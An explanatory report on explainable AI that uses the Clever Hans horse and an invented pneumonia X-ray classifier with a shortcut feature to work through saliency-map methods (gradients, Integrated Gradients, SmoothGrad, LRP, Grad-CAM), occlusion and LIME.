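# Explaining how an AI model behaves before trusting its results

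## Why examine how a model behaves before reading its results?

Explainable AI is research that tries to show why an AI model gave a particular output. Much of this work concerns large neural networks, which outperform older, simpler models on many tasks but contain too many adjustable numbers for anyone to trace a prediction by hand. Many researchers think people should study how such a model behaves before trusting its results, while others think a good record of correct predictions is enough. Psychologists in Berlin faced an early version of this problem in 1904 when they studied a horse.

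### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had taught him for four years. Each day, von Osten questioned him in front of visitors in a Berlin courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and one half, he tapped nine times and then ten, for nine tenths. He also gave the weekday for a date, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord.

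Many critics assumed a trick, but Hans also answered other people while von Osten was away. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched the horse and found no trickery. They did not explain how Hans got his answers, and they asked for further investigation. The psychologist Carl Stumpf took on that investigation, and his colleague Oskar Pfungst ran most of the experiments, which Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes in detail.

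The first experiments varied only whether the questioner knew the answer. The experimenters showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see. He tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so nobody knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each sum knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31.

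Hans then wore large blinders. He answered correctly in only two of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. Von Osten had at first allowed only smaller covers, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. He was right in 72% of those unclear trials, so anyone who assumed the covers had worked would have concluded that he did not need to see the questioner.

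Hans watched the questioner's head and body. After asking a question, people bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and he stopped. Pfungst learned to make these movements on purpose and could then get any answer from the horse without asking a question. Stumpf concluded that years of carrots and bread for correct answers had taught Hans to watch people's posture.

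The horse really did answer correctly, but only when somebody in the courtyard already knew the answer, so he was no use for finding answers that nobody there knew. Trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer exposed this without any theory of how Hans worked, which more demonstrations of the original kind could not have done. The discovery of the head movements then explained why he answered some people and not others, and why his answers got worse towards evening as the light faded.

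### A trained model and its data

A trained model is a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, using a formula whose adjustable numbers, the parameters, have already been set from earlier data. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use this definition in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* and point out that it covers both Newton's law of gravity and neural networks, which differ mainly in size. The parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or a patient's age, are called features.

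Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters until its answers match the known answers in a collection of examples, called the training data. They then measure the model on test data, examples they kept out of training.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Patients too ill to walk have their X-ray taken in bed with a portable machine, and technicians put a small metal marker in the corner of those films. To keep the arithmetic short, let the classifier have just two features: *m*, which is 1 if the film shows the marker and 0 if it does not, and *c*, the cloudiness of the lungs on a scale from 0 to 1. Training has produced this formula:

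score for "pneumonia" = 4*m* + 0.5*c*

The classifier gives each possible answer a class score, a number that a further step turns into a probability, and picks the answer with the higher score. The score for "no pneumonia" is always 2. The score for pneumonia is at least 4 for a film with the marker and at most 0.5 for a film without it, so the marker alone determines the answer, whatever the lungs show.

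The hospital tests the classifier on 1,000 of its own films. Of the 500 films with a marker, 450 show pneumonia, because they come from patients who cannot leave their beds, and those patients are the sickest. Of the 500 films without a marker, 50 show pneumonia. The classifier relies on the marker, so it is right on 450 films of each kind, or 90% overall. A second hospital then buys it. Technicians there use no markers, so the classifier answers "no pneumonia" every time. Of the hospital's next 1,000 patients, 300 have pneumonia. The classifier is right for 70% of the patients but misses all 300 who are ill.

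A shortcut is a feature, like the marker, that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. The test data did not reveal this shortcut because they came from the same hospital as the training data. Researchers have found shortcuts in real medical classifiers too. They call a difference between the conditions of training and those of use distribution shift. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a framework for managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises developers to report accuracy together with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

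This report often uses the gradient of a score, which is its slope, or how fast the score changes as a feature changes. If a score equals *x*² for a single feature *x*, it is 9 at *x* = 3 and 9.0601 at *x* = 3.01. The score has risen about six times as much as the feature, and the gradient at 3 is exactly 6. At *x* = 1 the gradient is only 2, so the gradient depends on the input and describes small changes around it. When a model has many features, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature. For the pneumonia score, the list is 4 for the marker and 0.5 for cloudiness. Those slopes are the same for every film because the formula is a weighted sum. In a neural network, they vary from input to input.

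### Kinds of explanation

Anyone who reads the formula above can tell what is wrong with the classifier. Researchers call a model like this one, whose workings a person can follow, interpretable, and they call the explanation it provides intrinsic. If the hospital had trained a neural network on the raw pixels, there would be no such formula to read, and the staff would need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. For example, they might cover the corner of a film and see whether the answer changes. The blinders on Hans served the same purpose, since nobody could read the horse's reasoning directly either.

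*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that post-hoc methods approximate the model instead of using its own computation, and the approximation can be inaccurate. Methods that intervene on the model's parts and measure the effect are less prone to this problem, but they produce many small findings that are hard to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

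Explanations can also be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behaviour across many inputs. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), language researchers commonly prefer local explanations because single predictions are easier to inspect.

The X-ray classifier shows how that preference can mislead. One film has the marker and a cloudiness of 0.2. Its pneumonia score is 4.1, with 4 from the marker and 0.1 from the lungs. Numbers like these, which are meant to measure how much each feature contributed to one output, are called attributions, and a heatmap that shows them over an image is called a saliency map. Another film has no marker and a cloudiness of 0.9. Its score is 0.45, all from the lungs. A doctor who saw only the second explanation would wrongly conclude that the classifier works from the lungs, as a radiologist does, even though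 the arithmetic for that film is correct.

### Three separate questions

People who ask whether they can trust a model often confuse three questions. One is whether the model is reliable. NIST uses a definition from an international standard, which says a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The conditions matter because a model can be reliable in one hospital and unreliable in another. In the invented case, suppose the requirement is nine right answers in ten.

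Another question is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model does. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration, scores the two separately for medical images. Under its definitions, a heatmap for pneumonia is plausible if it highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see the disease, and faithful only if it agrees with the mechanism behind the model's prediction. The Berlin horse also attracted plausible explanations. One critic was sure that von Osten signalled with his slouch hat, but Hans gave good answers to the explorer Carl Georg Schillings too, who usually wore a cap or nothing on his head.

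Even a faithful explanation shows only how the model works, which may differ from how the world works. Pneumonia clouds the lungs, but a metal marker on an X-ray is associated with pneumonia only because of the habits of one hospital's technicians. A faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on the marker would report a connection that has no medical basis. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a single framework for explanation methods, similarly notes that a system can be explainable without any guarantee that the explanation is faithful, identifies a cause, or helps the person who receives it.

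A few variations on the invented example show that the answers can differ. In the last two rows, the hospital has retrained its classifier on films with the corner cut off, so the score now depends on how cloudy the lungs are.

| Situation | Explanation given | Model reliable? | Explanation faithful? | Works as the world works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, first hospital | The marker decides | Yes | Yes | No |
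| Original classifier, first hospital | Cloudy lungs decide | Yes | No | No |
| Original classifier, second hospital | The marker decides | No | Yes | No |
| Retrained classifier, old machine whose blurred films make healthy lungs look cloudy | Cloudy lungs decide | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrained classifier, sharp films | The shape of the ribs decides | Yes | No | Yes |

The explanation is useful in the first row. Accuracy in the first hospital is good and gives nobody a reason to worry, but a person who knows that the classifier relies on the marker can predict its failure in the second hospital before any patient there is harmed. The second row is the dangerous one because the same good accuracy comes with an explanation that would reassure a doctor. Testing the classifier on a few hundred films from the second hospital is an easier safeguard than either explanation. That works if the buyer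 knows which conditions will change and can collect films with confirmed diagnoses. Researchers disagree over whether such testing can make explanation unnecessary.

### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of an output in light of the system's intended purpose. Explainability can answer how a system reached a decision, while interpretability can answer why it did so and what the decision means to the user. For the X-ray classifier, the weights 4 and 0.5 belong to explainability. Interpretability would require telling the doctor that a score of 4.1 mostly reflects that the patient was X-rayed in bed. NIST is revising the framework that contains these definitions.

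Many researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and those who separate them disagree on the difference. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in language software from industry and universities. Seven said that the terms were interchangeable. Ten tied interpretability to a model's inner workings, and ten described explainability as accounting for an output whatever happens inside, which nearly reverses NIST's usage. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but Gambhir and colleagues report that physicists also often swap the words. They define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to connect what one finds there with existing scientific knowledge. Their second definition comes close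 to asking whether the model works as the world works. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) instead says that interpretability gives insight into the data and explainability into the model. A company that advertises an "explainable" model could mean any of these things, so a buyer has to ask which.

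## How do saliency maps use a network's gradients?

Researchers use several formulas to calculate the attributions shown in a saliency map. Most start from the gradient, which a computer can calculate efficiently even for a very large network. The formulas measure different things, so the same bright patch can mean different things on different maps.

### From pixels to slopes

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and sends a result to the next layer. In most image networks, the units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which send the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Pixel values enter at the bottom, and the top layer produces the class scores.

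To find the gradient, software runs the network on the image, then uses backpropagation to work back from one class score, multiplying slopes layer by layer. A ReLU's slope is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. A single backward pass gives the score's slope for every pixel. Covering the pixels one by one would take 50,176 runs for a 224 by 224 image, the input size of the image network VGG-16.

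In the formulas below, x is the input and xᵢ is one of its features, here a pixel value. S(x) is the score of the class in question, and gᵢ(x) is the slope of that score with respect to feature i at x. Rᵢ is feature i's attribution.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the slopes directly:

Rᵢ = |gᵢ(x)|

In a weighted sum of pixel values, a pixel's weight shows how important it is. Close to any one image, a deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum, with the gradients of its score as the weights. A saliency map shows the size of these gradients and ignores their sign. A colour pixel has three gradients, for red, green and blue, and the map uses the one that is largest in size. The bright pixels are therefore those where a small change moves the score the most.

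Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels in a saliency map to lie on the object, and they entered a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects in photographs. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs with class labels but no object positions. A separate program spread the bright areas of each saliency map to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and they took boxes from the result. With five guesses per image, they failed on 46.4% of the test images, while the winner, who had trained on object positions, failed on 29.9%.

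In the pneumonia classifier, the marker has the largest slope on every film, so the saliency map would be brightest in the marker's corner even on a film with no marker. This is useful because it shows that adding a marker there would change the answer. It does not explain why one film without a marker scored 0.45, since that score came entirely from the lungs.

Removing the sign also hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class. For this reason, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves the plain gradient out of its comparison. Removing the sign can still make sense for photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a ball has negative slopes when it is dark on a bright background and positive slopes when it is white on a dark one.

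A worse defect appears in a tiny network from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It has one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A network's output might rise from 0 to 1 as a feature x goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map gives the feature no importance, although the output would have been 0 without it. Researchers call this saturation. In an image network, the score for "cat" may stop rising once the picture contains plenty of fur, so the gradients for the fur pixels are close to zero even though the fur produced the score.

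### Gradient times input

Multiplying each slope by the feature's own value gives a measure of contribution instead of sensitivity:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × gᵢ(x)

The earlier attributions for the pneumonia classifier, such as 4 from the marker and 0.1 from the lungs, were products of this kind. On a film without a marker, the empty corner gets an attribution of 0.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with money. Suppose somebody puts $100,000 into an investment that will multiply by 1.05 in ten years, and $1,000 into another that will multiply by 10. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000. You need the slopes to decide what to change, but to explain the total you need to multiply each slope by the amount invested.

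Multiplying each input by its gradient gives products that add up exactly to the score when the score is a weighted sum with no constant, but usually not when the function is nonlinear. For x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6, so the product is 18, twice the actual output of 9. Saturation also remains a problem, because a gradient of 0 makes the product 0 whatever the input is.

Smilkov and colleagues note that multiplying the slopes by the pixel values also makes maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge between black and white can appear in the map even when the slopes contain no edge. A pixel with the value 0 always gets 0 in the map, so if the image format stores black as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

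### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to repair saturation while keeping the contributions in balance. The method needs a second input, the baseline, which represents the absence of any signal. For images they used a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the slopes along the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

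Here b is the baseline, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. With a black baseline, the photograph brightens gradually along the path from black to its normal exposure.

In the saturation example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the path passes through the points 2t. Writing f′ for the slope of f:

R = (2 − 0) × ∫₀¹ f′(2t) dt = 2 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The slope is 1 during the first half of the path, where 2t is below 1, and 0 during the second half. The feature therefore gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). For x² at 3, the same calculation gives 3 × ∫₀¹ 6t dt = 3 × 3 = 9, the correct total.

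For any number of features, the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. Many other paths from the baseline to the input would preserve it. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable features with equal values.

Software approximates the integral by averaging slopes at evenly spaced points. In the saturation example, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an attribution of 0.8. Using 25 points gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is off.

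"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The method highlighted a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, with positive attributions around the edges and negative ones inside, which suggested that the network relied on the lesions' boundaries. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a baseline image, but this does not guarantee that each attribution is meaningful. Researchers have since proved limits on what such attributions can show.

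### How the baseline changes the picture

Each attribution is correct relative to its baseline. In the saturation example, the feature's attribution is 0.5 if the baseline is 0.5 instead of 0, and 0 if the baseline is 1, because the output there is already 1.

In an image, a pixel that matches the baseline gets nothing whatever its slope, because xᵢ − bᵢ is 0. With a black baseline, black pixels always stay dark on the map. The X-ray classifier shows how much this can hide. Metal and cloudy lungs both look white on a film, so suppose the classifier reads its two features from brightness: a black film has *m* = 0 and *c* = 0, and a white film has *m* = 1 and *c* = 1. These are the attributions for the film with a marker and a cloudiness of 0.2:

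| Baseline | Marker | Lungs | Total | Score minus baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black film | 4 × (1 − 0) = 4 | 0.5 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 − 0 = 4.1 |
| White film | 4 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 0.5 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.4 | −0.4 | 4.1 − 4.5 = −0.4 |

Both rows satisfy completeness. A doctor who saw only the map with the white baseline would find no trace of the marker that decided the answer.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. A near-zero score is not enough, because tiny adjustments to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and those adjustments can then show up in the map. Both a black image and an image of pure noise qualify, but they found that black may show edges more cleanly. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give other common choices: the average of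 the data, examples drawn from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image. With a blurred copy, only pixels that blurring changes can receive credit, so large areas of even colour receive none. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should publish theirs alongside the map.

Gradient times input also gives a score of zero to any pixel stored as 0. These pixels aren't always black, because developers often subtract the average from the pixel values before training. In that case 0 stands for an average shade, and average-coloured pixels disappear from the map.

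### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps made from raw gradients look speckled, with bright dots scattered over areas that seem irrelevant. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) show one cause using a video of an athlete lifting a barbell. From frame to frame, the gradient of VGG-16's "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. Smilkov and colleagues found the same in a still image. They made changes too small to see, and the network classified every version correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel varied widely.

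Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average the slopes over many noisy copies of the image:

Rᵢ = (1/n) × [gᵢ(x + e₁) + gᵢ(x + e₂) + … + gᵢ(x + eₙ)]

Each e is a fresh set of random noise that the method adds to the pixels, and n is the number of copies. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values gave the best results, and the maps hardly changed beyond about 50 copies. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) classifies SmoothGrad as an extension to other gradient methods, and users can average Integrated Gradients maps in the same way.

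Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 random images and judged the SmoothGrad maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. This is evidence that the maps look plausible, but they had no independent record of what the network used, so they could not check whether the maps were accurate. They acknowledged that the scattered dots might accurately show how the network decides, in which case smoothing would remove real information.

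SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. In the example, the range is 0 to 2, so 10% noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The slope is nonzero below x = 1, but a noisy copy of x = 2 falls there less than once in a million draws.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation is older than SmoothGrad and gets a clean picture differently, by altering the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, developed it from a method called the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which failed to produce sharp images from the upper layers of their network. The methods differ in what they let through at each ReLU. Suppose three units have these totals on the way up and receive these slopes on the way down:

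| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total on the way up | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Slope arriving from above | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Plain gradient passes down | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Deconvnet passes down | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Guided backpropagation passes down | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The plain gradient blocks units whose total input is negative, the deconvnet blocks negative slopes, and guided backpropagation blocks both. In a guided backpropagation map, a pixel therefore stands out only if at least one path connects it to the score through active units with positive slopes all the way (*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2023). Most pixels have no such path, so the map is mostly empty and looks crisp.

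The values in these crisper maps are no longer the network's gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, object that guided backpropagation cannot identify features that count against the class. It also does not help with saturation, because it still blocks every unit with a negative total. In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, it produced the sharpest maps on some images but failed on others, especially those with a plain background.

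### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, restores the negative evidence and the running total that guided backpropagation throws away. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score at the top of the network and divide it among the units one layer down. Each of those units divides its share, called its relevance, among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. Samek and colleagues compare this to electric current, where whatever flows into a junction must flow out again. The basic rule is:

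Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the layer above, zᵢⱼ is the input that j receives from unit i (i's output times the weight between them), and zⱼ is j's total input. Σⱼ adds up the shares of relevance that i gets from every unit above it.

Preserving the total is not enough to make an explanation sensible. Bach and colleagues show that a rule can preserve it while sharing out relevance by size alone, ignoring signs. Every pixel's relevance then has the same sign as the score, so no pixel can count against it.

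The basic rule becomes erratic when zⱼ is close to zero. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives 5 from one unit and −4.99 from another, its total is 0.01 and the shares are 500 and −499. Bach and colleagues add a small number, ε, to the size of the total, which keeps the shares from becoming so large but loses some relevance. A later version, the gamma rule, favours positive contributions. It replaces each weight w by w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number the user picks. With γ = 1, the contributions in the example become 10 and −4.99, and the shares are about 2 and −1.

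Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different explanations for networks that compute the same thing. A simplified version of their example has the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. One network computes max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) in a single unit. Another uses an extra unit to compute max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂). The outputs are identical for all inputs of zero or more, and both are 1 here. If the biases take no relevance, LRP divides the first network's output in the proportion 3 to −1, giving 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. In the second network, the final unit receives 2 and −1, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. Training could produce either network by chance. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

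Whether the objection holds depends on the LRP rule. If the rule assigns biases their share of the relevance, both networks give 3 and −1, the same as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with a negligible ε always equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. This form of LRP therefore also fails the saturation example. Variants such as the gamma rule exist partly to avoid noisy gradients.

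LRP is fast because it needs only one backward pass. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues produced 204 LRP maps a second, compared with 5.8 from a version of Integrated Gradients that evaluated the network 25 times per image. In their maps, Integrated Gradients scattered positive and negative values over individual pixels, while LRP, with a mixture of rules, gave fewer negative values and tended to mark whole parts of objects.

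### Grad-CAM

Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, someone may want to know which part produced the score for "cat" and which produced the score for "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues found in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for both. Their own method uses feature maps from higher up in the network.

Many image networks are convolutional, which means that each unit looks for a pattern in one small area and the network repeats the search across the whole picture. The results for one pattern form a grid called a feature map, with a large number wherever the pattern is strong. In the last convolutional layer the patterns are complex enough to correspond to parts of objects, and the grid still records where they are. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and then adds the maps together:

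aₖ = (1/Z) × Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

L(p) = max(0, Σₖ aₖ × Aₖ(p))

Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k at position p, and ∂S/∂Aₖ(p) is the slope of the class score S with respect to that value. The weight aₖ is the average of this slope over all Z positions. L(p) is the brightness of the final map at position p.

For example, a network might have two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. If the four slopes for map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, its weight is their average, 0.5. If those for map 2 are −0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, its weight is −0.3.

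| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.3 × 2 = −0.6 | 0 |

The result is 2 at the top left and 0 everywhere else. The pattern at the bottom right lowered the score, but the last step removes it. Selvaraju and colleagues included that step because negative areas probably belong to other classes, and without it the maps sometimes spread beyond the object. Averaging the slopes also loses information. In this example, the slope at the top left could be 0.8, but the method uses the average, 0.5. The values in a Grad-CAM map therefore need not add up to the score.

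Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they are built from coarse feature maps. By its last convolutional layer, VGG-16 has reduced a 224-by-224-pixel image to a 14-by-14 grid, so each cell stands for a 16-by-16-pixel block. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, but the smooth blobs contain no more detail than the original 196 numbers. On an X-ray, Grad-CAM could highlight the corner of the film without showing a doctor whether the marker or something beside it was responsible for the prediction. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers distinguished classes much less well. They instead multiplied the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, which kept the fine lines, such as a cat's stripes, inside the region for the right class.

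Another test used the maps to draw boxes around objects with VGG-16. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM was wrong 56.5% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient. An earlier method called CAM was wrong 57.2% of the time, but unlike Grad-CAM, it required rebuilding and retraining the network, which raised the network's classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

### Vision transformers

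Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. A step called attention then updates each patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of all the others. Users can still apply Grad-CAM by arranging the patches back into a grid, but the map is no finer than the patches, and after several rounds of attention a patch's numbers may describe other parts of the picture.

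Attention also complicates methods that divide up the score, because it multiplies two quantities that the network computes. If a weight of 3 multiplies a value of 2, the output is 6. The slope with respect to each factor equals the other factor, so gradient times input assigns 6 to both, for a total of 12. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero assigns 3 to each. An LRP rule could do the same, or it could treat the weight as fixed and assign all 6 to the value, and this choice changes the map.

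For years researchers wrote LRP rules for one type of network at a time. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a version that works on the individual operations inside a network instead of its layers. Standard software already records those operations to calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP sends relevance back along the same record. A vision transformer consists of such operations too, so DynamicLRP should extend to it without new rules for each design.

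### What a bright region means

Before comparing saliency maps, a reader needs to know how each one converts numbers into colours. A few pixels usually have far larger slopes than the rest, and if the colour scale stretches to include them, the map can be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. When users scale each map separately in this way, equally bright spots on two maps may represent different values.

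A saliency map can also highlight a region where the image is blank. Bach and colleagues explain that part of the evidence for a handwritten 1 is the absence of the top bar that would make it a 7. Their network represented blank pixels with a nonzero value, so layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) could assign relevance to them.

| Method | What a bright region means | Why a region that matters can stay dark |
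|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | A small change to these pixels would change the score a lot | The score has levelled off |
| Gradient times input | The pixel values multiplied by their slopes are large, which equals their contribution if the score is a weighted sum | The pixels have the value 0, or the score has levelled off |
| Integrated Gradients | Moving from the baseline to the real image, these pixels account for much of the change in score | The pixels match the baseline |
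| SmoothGrad | Small changes here affect the score in most of the noisy copies | The score has levelled off, or positive and negative slopes cancel |
| Guided backpropagation | Active units with positive slopes connect these pixels to the score | The pixels count against the class |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | These pixels received a large share when the chosen rule divided up the score | The rule sent the share elsewhere, for example to the biases |
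| Grad-CAM | Patterns that raise this class score on average are strong in this part of the image | The patterns there lower the score |

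## How do LIME and Shapley methods divide a prediction among its features?

Gradient methods need access to a network's gradients, but a hospital that buys a classifier may only be able to send it X-ray films and read the scores. Several other methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. They change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs.

### Occlusion

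The simplest method hides part of the input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class most, so a strong response inside a network doesn't prove that the answer depends on it.

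The size of the square affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 pixels the best compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. The square's colour also matters because it is the baseline. A black patch over the marker on an X-ray film would lower the pneumonia score from 4.1 to 0.1, but a white patch might look like another marker.

Occlusion gives misleading totals when features work together. Take an invented risk score:

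f = 10a + 20b + 30ab

Suppose a model gives a patient 10 points for a fever, 20 for a cough, and another 30 for having both. A patient with both symptoms scores 60. Removing the fever lowers the score by 40, and removing the cough lowers it by 50. These losses add up to 90, more than the whole score, because each includes the 30 points for having both symptoms. Occlusion, which measures these losses, can also give features too little credit. If two markers are present and either is enough to trigger a classifier, hiding one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both of them zero.

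### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides many combinations of parts and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make a large number of altered copies. Each copy keeps a random selection of the parts and loses the rest, with lost patches turned grey.
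3. Run the model on every copy and record its probability for the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the parts to the recorded probabilities, using only a limited number of parts. The coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME picks the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

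In the sum over the altered copies z, f(z) is the model's output for a copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy kept. D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues make this penalty infinite for any formula with more than K parts.

If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, LIME might show sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. It took about ten minutes to explain one from Inception, a large image network.

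Formulas of this kind cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no patch is responsible for the label. In *Explainable AI techniques* (2025), written for the French data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat add that inputs with very many features need a very large number of copies, and that the results can be unstable with fewer. Grouping pixels into patches reduces this problem, but the explanation then depends on how the software drew the patches.

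### How wide is the neighbourhood?

The choice of σ can reverse an explanation. Suppose LIME perturbs a single feature and fits a straight line to the model's scores at five points:

| Distance from the input | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

With σ = 1, the outer points have almost no weight and the line's slope is −1.0, so the explanation is that the feature lowers the score. With σ = 3, the outer points have enough weight to make the slope +1.1, so the explanation is that the feature raises the score. Both explanations are correct for their own neighbourhoods, but a user normally sees only one.

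Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found the same reversal in a model trained on wine data. They analysed the version of LIME for tables, which by default divides each feature into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data. A copy counts as close to the original if many of its features fall in the same ranges as the original's. All the coefficients shrink towards zero when the neighbourhood is extremely narrow, so they recommend a wide one and consider the default width satisfactory.

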